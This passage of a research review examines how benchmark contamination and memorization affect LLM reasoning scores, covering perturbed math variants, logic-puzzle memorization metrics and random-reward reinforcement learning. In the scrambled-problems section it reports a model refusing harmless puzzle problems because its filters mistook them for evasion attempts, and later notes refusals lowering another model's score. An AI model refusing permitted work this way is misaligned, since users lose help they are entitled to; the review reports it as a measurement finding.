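| Qwen2.5-32B (before RL) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 0.70 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 0.97 |

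In Yao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell the most, though it had no reinforcement learning. It lost 94.5% of its score under strict scoring and 38.5% under loose scoring. Its five RL-trained descendants lost 23% to 50% under strict scoring and 3% to 17% under loose scoring. They also lost fewer percentage points than the base model on both measures. Yao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial heuristics and fail to generalize beyond specific numbers. They attribute the drops to a mix of contamination and unstable reasoning.

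Yao and colleagues' abstract reports average strict declines for RL-trained models of 47.9% on AMC23, 58.8% on AIME24 and 72.9% on AIME25, but these averages include Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, which had no reinforcement learning. Without it, they are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%. The larger declines on the later tests are also consistent with strict scoring, which lowers scores by a larger percentage when models are less accurate, and the models were least accurate on AIME25. If contamination were the cause, the declines should be larger on the older tests. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B came out in 2024, before anyone had seen the AIME25 problems, yet its strict score on that test fell by 100%, from 4.8% to zero.

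For the strong models, chance errors explain nearly all of the gap between average and strict scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 99.2% of the AMC23 variants. If its errors were independent, it would solve all five variants of a problem 96.1% of the time (0.992⁵), which is close to its strict score of 96.4%.

The loose score is the better basis for a perturbation gap. In Yao and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B had a gap of 14.2 points on AMC23. RL training narrowed the gap in all five of the model's descendants, to between 1.9 points (Skywork-OR1-Math-7B) and 11.2 (Oat-Zero-7B). The base model's large gap probably comes from Qwen2.5's exposure to public benchmarks in pretraining.

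A few results fit the authors' suspicion. On AIME24, the gap was 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B and 11.7 for Oat-Zero-7B. SRPO-Qwen-32B had a gap of 8.7 points on that test, while its base model had a gap of 0.9. On AMC23, its gap was about twice the base model's. Something in the training of Oat-Zero-7B and SRPO-Qwen-32B may have favoured the original problems. However, a model that solves very few problems can't have a large gap, and with only 30 or 40 problems per test, sampling error could account for several points.

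Under strict scoring, which requires a model to solve every variant, the two base models kept about a tenth of their average accuracy, while the models trained from them kept 58% to 81%. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this improvement, which is encouraging for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, since Light-R1, for example, also learned by imitation. But models that had only memorized particular numbers would not have become so much more consistent on new ones.

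### Scrambled problems

By 2026, the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on these competitions, and researchers looked for other ways to make them fail. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers and answers of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems but scrambles the text in 13 ways. Some scrambles reverse the letters of each word or mix the letters of two problems. Others write the text into a grid, down one column and up the next. The prompt explains how to undo the scrambling.

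Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models with public weights. Claude Opus 4.6's average fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

They interpret the public models' results as overfitting to standard formatting. As with GSM-SEM, stored answers can't be the cause, because the right answers never changed. A simpler explanation is that unscrambling is hard for systems that process text in multi-letter tokens. All the models did fairly well when the scrambling only replaced words, and the public ones did worst when it broke words into single letters. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on AIME 2024 fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid to 65% when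 it ran up and down the columns. On another grid task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average, close to the limit of 32,000, and solved none of the problems. Asking the models only to write out the unscrambled problem would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty reading the text.

Adding distracting text has a smaller effect on strong models. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences containing numbers to AIME25 problems, up to twice as many as in the original problem. The accuracy of o3 fell from 88.7% to 80.7%.

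### How Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can search their own training data, which outside researchers usually cannot do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, combines such searches with task variants and other checks.

CharXiv Reasoning is a test of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the test's images out of the training data but found most of its question-and-answer pairs there as text. It then rewrote 100 questions or charts to change the answer while keeping the difficulty roughly the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the rewritten versions, and models from Google and OpenAI also did better on the latter. A model can therefore have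 a test's answers in its training data without gaining much from them, although 100 questions are too few to rule out a benefit of several points.

Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, in the training data. It saw no easy way to write enough equally difficult variants, so it left that test out of the system card.

For BrowseComp, which tests a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic removed the search tools and the reasoning step. The model still answered 24.0% of questions correctly, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. Some responses contained long chains of deduction. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this the better upper limit on memorization.

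In SWE-bench, models fix real problems in open-source software. Anthropic looked for signs of copying in their solutions instead of writing variants of the problems. An automated auditor built on Claude compared every model's code with the reference solution and estimated the probability of memorization. Identical comments or unusual identical code raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. Anthropic then removed every problem for which any model's estimate exceeded a threshold and scored the models again on the rest.

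Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version of the test, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 80.8%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they scored 77.8% and 53.4%. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every threshold, and Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

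This doesn't quite follow, as kmdupr33's simulation in *anthropic-error* helps to show. It has 500 problems, of which an older model solves about 80%. A newer model also solves half of the rest, and each additional solution gets a raised memorization score, as if memorization explained the entire gain. These settings imply that the newer model leads by about 10 points without a filter. Under Anthropic's filtering rule, its lead is between 4 and 5 points at a threshold of 0.7 and still about 1 point at 0.3. The lead persists because the simulated auditor gives many memorized solutions a low score.

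The simulation's numbers are invented, and its lead shrinks faster than the real one did, but it shows that a surviving lead is weak evidence of real improvement unless the auditor catches most memorized solutions. The system card does not report how many the auditor misses. On SWE-bench Pro, removing 15% of the problems could not have erased a 24-point lead even if Claude Mythos Preview had been the only model to solve them. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have memorized some of the harder flagged problems. Similar gains on internal tests that were not in any training data are better evidence that most of the improvement is real.

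### Consistency on easy, unpublished questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison that VAR-MATH lacks by applying all-correct scoring to newly written questions that the models could not have memorized. The questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They come in families of four, each with an original and three variants of similar difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models had got wrong at least once.

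Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of n answers are right, the probability that k answers drawn at random are all right is

pass^k = [c(c − 1) … (c − k + 1)] / [n(n − 1) … (n − k + 1)]

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only (5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3) = 33%. The strictest score multiplies the pass^4 of all four questions in a family, so it requires 16 right answers in a row. The table shows some averages, in percent.

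| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer must be right. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall. Memorized originals can't explain the wider gap. For the 12 best models, pass^4 on the originals and on the variants differs by at most 4.5 points. Among families with a failure, the original is the question a model fails most often in about a quarter of cases, as expected by chance.

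Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the strictest measure at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a low strict score can reflect limited reasoning as well as memorization.

Failures were often specific to one version of a question. If a model's failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 0.938⁴ = 77.4% on the strictest measure, not far below its actual 80.5%. Different models tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions had 11 combined. Reviewers had checked that all four questions had the same logic and a clear answer, so small edits can make a question much harder for models in ways that careful people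 overlook.

Kelly and colleagues did find some instances of the behavior that Huang and colleagues had described. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. An AI judge assigned these labels, and people only spot-checked them. These errors make up less than 1% of all responses, but most of the questions don't involve famous puzzles, so the rate is probably higher on those that do.

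## Logic puzzles: measuring memorization while a model trains

Researchers who study a finished model usually have to guess what it was trained on. If they train the model themselves, they know which tasks it has seen and can test each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) during training. Several groups have done this with knights-and-knaves puzzles.

### Puzzles that a program can write, solve and change

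Every character in such a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes a statement, and the solver works out each character's kind. Suppose Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "Oliver and I are the same kind." If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's statement would be false if Jacob were a knight and true if he were a knave, and both are impossible. So Oliver is a knight, and his statement must be true, which makes Jacob a knave.

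For *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates these puzzles for two to eight people. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, at most 256, so the program tries them all and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one fits. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, and roughly 30% have a single solution, so the supply of new test puzzles is practically unlimited.

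The program can also change a puzzle automatically. To change the logic, it redraws one statement, or a single claim within it, until the puzzle has exactly one solution that differs from the old one. Other changes affect only the text.

| Change | The puzzle now | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver: "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob: "Oliver and I are the same kind." | Oliver knight, Jacob knave |
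| One claim | Oliver: "I am a knight and Jacob is a knight." | Both knights |
| Whole statement | Oliver: "If I am a knight, Jacob is a knight." | Both knights |
| Reordering | Jacob speaks first. | Oliver knight, Jacob knave |
| Role flip | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie. Oliver: "I am a knave and Jacob is a knight." | Oliver knave, Jacob knight |

The number of people and the maximum complexity of the statements stay the same, so the variants should be about as hard as the originals.

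### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues combined two measurements into a memorization score, LiMem (short for "local inconsistency-based memorization"):

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after they are changed. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles and also solves the changed versions of 540 of those 900, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 0.6. LiMem is accuracy × (1 − consistency), which here is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, so the model solves 36% of the puzzles only in their original form.

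LiMem can rise even as a model becomes more robust. Suppose the same model had solved only 200 puzzles before training, 60 of them consistently, for a consistency of 0.3 and a LiMem of 0.14. Training doubled its consistency, but LiMem still rose because the model solved many more puzzles overall, including more that it solved inconsistently.

Unlike the perturbation gap, LiMem doesn't fall when a model solves a variant after failing the original. Unreliable reasoning therefore affects it as well as memorization, as with VAR-MATH's strict score. A model that has memorized nothing and solves each version independently with probability p has an average LiMem of p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.5. Calculating LiMem on new puzzles as well helps separate the two causes, much as Huang and colleagues compared MATH's training and test problems.

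### What supervised fine-tuning did to the score

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for 5, usually on 1,000 puzzles of one size. In some runs the training data contained only the answers, and in others it also included reasoning steps generated by the puzzle program.

GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on its easier training puzzles. LiMem reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. For the larger puzzles, the models were less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones, as expected if they had memorized solutions. For three-person puzzles, they were about equally consistent on both, so the evidence of memorization there is weaker.

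Changing the logic of a puzzle produced higher memorization scores than changing the names or the order of the statements. Xie and colleagues infer that the models could understand the same puzzle in a different form. But reordering the statements leaves the answer unchanged, so a model could also answer correctly from memory. Changing the logic is therefore the better test.

Role flips had the largest effect. The models solved almost none of the flipped puzzles, and Llama3-8B's LiMem was about 80%. But when consistency is near zero, LiMem nearly equals accuracy on the original puzzles. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. A model could make that mistake on a puzzle it had never seen, so the 80% is not an estimate of how many puzzles Llama3-8B had memorized.

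The models also learned to solve new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles (a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right). As training went on, LiMem rose and inconsistency fell, as in the example above. Memorization and the ability to solve new puzzles grew together, so a high LiMem doesn't mean that a model has failed to generalize.

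Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which solved training puzzles the model would still solve after they were changed. For Llama3-8B on three-person puzzles, a classifier that used the model's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for one that used features of the text, such as wording and length. Both did better than chance, but neither could reliably identify individual memorized puzzles.

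### Logic-RL: the same score under reinforcement learning

A different team, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), applied LiMem to reinforcement learning in *Logic-RL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a seven-billion-parameter model, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. A completely correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one −1.5 and a missing or unreadable one −2. The model also gained 1 point if it put its reasoning and answer in the required format and lost 1 point if it didn't. The team used a modified version of REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO. Training took 3,600 steps with a batch size of eight, or about six passes over the puzzles if the batch size counts puzzles.

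Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training set, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model had learned a method that works on new puzzles, but it could still have memorized some of the training puzzles. The team therefore altered those puzzles, either by replacing one person's statement or by reordering the statements.

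For comparison, they trained the same starting model by rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model attempts each puzzle several times, a program keeps the shortest correct attempt, and the model learns to imitate it. They plotted test accuracy on new puzzles against LiMem on the training puzzles throughout each run. With rejection sampling, LiMem rose quickly while test accuracy improved only slightly. Test accuracy rose much further with reinforcement learning, and LiMem barely increased or even fell.

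This model solved most puzzles, so its low LiMem means that it must have solved most of the changed versions too, unlike a model whose LiMem is low because it solves very little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved its score mainly through skill. The low LiMem is also more informative than it would be on a task where memorization was impossible. Eight random guesses at a three-person puzzle include the right answer about two-thirds of the time, so the model had many chances to be rewarded for lucky answers and memorize them.

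The contrast with rejection sampling is less convincing, because the two methods used very different training text. The starting model solved 40% of three-person puzzles and only 2% of seven-person ones, so its shortest correct attempts probably included many lucky guesses. Imitating them would teach a model to answer briefly. Under reinforcement learning, the model kept learning from new attempts as it improved, and its responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens. A fairer comparison would have trained the rejection-sampling model on long, careful solutions.

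Unreliable reasoning may also explain part of the difference in LiMem. A model that has memorized nothing would have a LiMem of about p(1 − p), which is 0.15 at 19% accuracy, 0.24 at 40% and 0.10 at 89%. A training method can therefore raise LiMem by leaving the model at middling accuracy, or lower it by bringing the model to high accuracy. The published curves show LiMem only for the training puzzles, so they can't separate this effect from memorization.

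It's unclear how far the result extends. Training made only six passes over the puzzles, compared with 50 for Llama3-8B in the earlier experiment, and longer runs over a fixed pool may turn out differently. A larger model might also memorize more readily. The same procedure solves every knights-and-knaves puzzle, which makes it worth learning: assume that someone is a knight, follow the consequences and backtrack from contradictions. Memorization may help more on tasks that have less in common, such as software repair. Xie, Gao and colleagues caution that their dataset is small and that the findings may not carry over to realistic mathematics or programming.

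The timing of the measurement can matter too. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models can lose the ability to solve some tasks while their average accuracy rises. They compared each task's best success rate so far with its current one:

net gain = gain from the start to the best point − loss since the best point

In one experiment, researchers saved the successful attempts from a reinforcement-learning run and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them in their original order. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, the model gained 54.0 percentage points by its best point and later lost 9.5, for a net gain of 44.5. Only 27% of the puzzles improved without a detectable setback. A model whose ability fluctuates like this may solve an original puzzle but fail its variant at one checkpoint, then do the reverse at the next.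 LiMem counts only the first case, so measuring it at several checkpoints is safer than measuring it at one.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize and reinforcement learning generalize?

The Logic-RL team saw their result as support for a claim made a month earlier in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning. That paper used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and a navigation task based on real streets. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and directions were compass points such as "north". In the test, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and directions were relative, such as "left".

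The researchers took one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows performance under the changed rules, in percent. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
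|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The direction is the same in all four rows, but the gains from reinforcement learning in the card game are small and depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from the verifier. In the text version, the gain was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking and only 0.5 with one round. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised stage, because the untrained model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. It also couldn't restore performance under the new rules when that stage had gone on too long.

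The drop under supervised fine-tuning was real, but "memorizes" may be the wrong word for it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the drop on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then gave the models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, the models did about as well as they had on the original task. The models could still solve new puzzles but ignored the instructions, which had never varied during training. Llama3-8B's failure on role flips may have a similar cause.

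When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training, for example by replacing "up" and "down" with random words, the models followed new instructions much better. Adding worked reasoning helped them with harder puzzles, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. However, the worked reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The experiment shows that models can learn a general method by imitation, but reinforcement learning had helped to find that method.

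The amount of data also matters. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses many attempts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse. The difference nearly disappeared when supervised fine-tuning used as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning had, about 39,000. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts eliminated it, perhaps because these still contained useful steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of attempts, 90% from the reinforcement-learning-trained model and 10% from a larger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

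These scores measure transfer to other subjects, so they don't show whether either model had memorized its training problems. Some may also reflect formatting. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would get about 10%, which suggests it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Even so, Hou and colleagues make a strong case that earlier comparisons put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the supervised training in the original comparison did not use long worked reasoning.

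The other half of the slogan also needs qualifying, because reinforcement learning can make a model memorize. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models with GRPO for one epoch on 3,609 factual questions. If a model writes something false in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole attempt. Atmakuru and Goyal turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions and tested whether the models became more likely to choose the false answers.

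On average, the models chose false statements from rewarded attempts 4.83 percentage points more often after the relevant training step. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements they had made about questions outside the training set, so a general change in the models' confidence is unlikely to have caused the effect. Retracting a false statement later in the same attempt made almost no difference to the effect, which was generally stronger on questions that the models seldom answered correctly. Unlike the logic puzzles, these were isolated facts with no general method behind them, and the models memorized some of them in a single pass.

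## Recall from pretraining and the random-reward results

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at using answers it memorized in pretraining. This possibility became a major subject of dispute when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) showed that a model's mathematics score can rise steeply even when its attempts are rewarded at random.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a public set of math problems, varying only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gain in percentage points under each rule.

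| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse under random rewards.

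### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so random rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues traced the remaining effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability reaches the upper limit, GRPO stops applying rewards to it but still applies penalties. The reverse holds at the lower limit.

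*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping can favor tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, 0.4 or 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall to its lower limit of 0.68 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore only raise that token's probability. Over many steps, random rewards would make the model's already likely outputs even more likely.

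When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably, and runs with different random seeds improved or got worse by chance. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping bias is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggested that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

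Whatever the mechanism, random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The MATH-500 problems and their answers may have been in its pretraining data, in which case reinforcement learning made them easier to recall. Or the model may have had a general skill that it didn't use consistently.

Shao and colleagues favored the second explanation. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, achieving most of the gain from random rewards without any training. The same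 opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

This is good evidence that the model had a useful habit to amplify, but it doesn't rule out recall. If the pretraining data included benchmark problems with Python solutions, writing code could also help the model retrieve those solutions.

### Finishing incomplete problems

Wu and colleagues tested for leaked problems by giving models only the beginning of each one. For example, they cut off one MATH-500 problem after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different problem.

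The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly, in percent, after seeing 80%, 60% or 40% of the problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 80% | 60% | 40% | Llama3.1-8B: 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
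| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

The results from giving the models the first 80% of each problem are less informative, because competition problems often end in a stock phrase such as "Find m + n". Both models completed some AIME 2025 problems that they can't have seen. But a model is very unlikely to guess the last 40% of a problem word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced it for more than half of MATH-500, so it had almost certainly seen many of these problems. That doesn't prove that recall caused the gain from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that the model could not have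 seen.

### Random rewards on new arithmetic

They wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 expressions for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A model will rarely get every decimal right, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would teach it very little. Wu and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on how close the model's answer a is to the true answer b:

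r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 to the problem above earns 0.9998. An answer of 8,500 earns 0.495, because it is off by more than 1 but by only about 1% of the true value.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on 5-step problems, which largely disappeared on 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which are high for bad answers and low for good ones, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

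Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if strong mathematical ability were enough for random rewards to work, those rewards should also have worked on the new arithmetic problems.

### Is arithmetic a fair control?

RandomCalculation doesn't require the same skills as MATH-500, which weakens this argument. To solve a competition problem, a model has to choose a method, and a habit such as writing Python may help it do so. RandomCalculation specifies every operation, so the model only has to carry them out accurately. The experiment also used different training problems and a different measure of success, so leakage was not the only thing that changed.

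In explaining the role of clipping, Wu and colleagues report that tokens in the 10-step calculations typically had probabilities around 0.5, where clipping has little effect, while correct answers to MATH-500 typically had high probabilities. But a model can give a correct answer a high probability either because it remembers the answer or because it is good at solving that kind of problem. A fair control would use new problems that the model can already solve reasonably often.

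Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On the newer AIME 2025, rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports the contamination hypothesis, but each test has only 30 problems. Versions of the older problems with different numbers, like those in VAR-MATH, would allow a closer comparison.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation, which they call model-task alignment. They predict that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k, whether or not it has seen the test. One of their benchmarks is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, which defines new mathematical operations for the model to apply. Neither model they used could complete any truncated Operation problem exactly. The table shows accuracy in percent.

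| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (varied reasoning) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |

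Random rewards improved both models on Operation, so contamination isn't necessary for such gains. But alignment isn't a very precise explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B started with higher accuracy on BBH, which the researchers class as weakly aligned, than on Operation, which they class as strongly aligned. Some of the gain on Operation may also have come from learning the answer format, since rewarding only the format added 10 points.

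More recent evidence comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of its original training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained these copies on newly generated school word problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of such problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. The next stage of pretraining used more carefully selected and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of this text, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before training with rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

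Leaked test questions can't explain these gains, because the questions were new. But the gains were unreliable. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the average gain, and random rewards raised accuracy by more than 10 points in only three of the twelve copies from this later stage. In another copy, random rewards lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, one from each stage, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The later copy gained more on average, whichever copy had generated the rollouts. Chen, Li and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both copies trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers.

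In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Picking the best run by its test score exaggerates the typical effect, but the model can't have been recalling answers to gibberish questions. Training probably strengthened a general way of responding to math problems. On MATH-500, this may have happened alongside recall, and these experiments don't measure how much each contributed.

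### Looking for recall inside the model

The contamination hypothesis has to explain why a model that had stored so many answers got half of them wrong before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the internals of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained with unreliable rewards. They focused on questions the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards.

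They began with perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln P(y_t | the question and the tokens before y_t))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Training with incorrect rewards lowered the perplexity of MATH-500's answers but raised that of the full text. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was retrieving answers instead of reasoning. In Llama, both perplexities rose. A fall in answer perplexity is weak evidence of retrieval on its own, because any training that makes correct answers more likely will lower it.

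The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Researchers often think factual knowledge is stored mainly in the feed-forward parts. Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much accuracy this restored. Feed-forward signals restored more than attention signals, and the effect dropped sharply after layer 20. From this and other measurements, they inferred that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers turn the signal into an answer.

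To test whether these layers cause the improvement, they reset the feed-forward weights to their values from before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percent accuracy on questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right.
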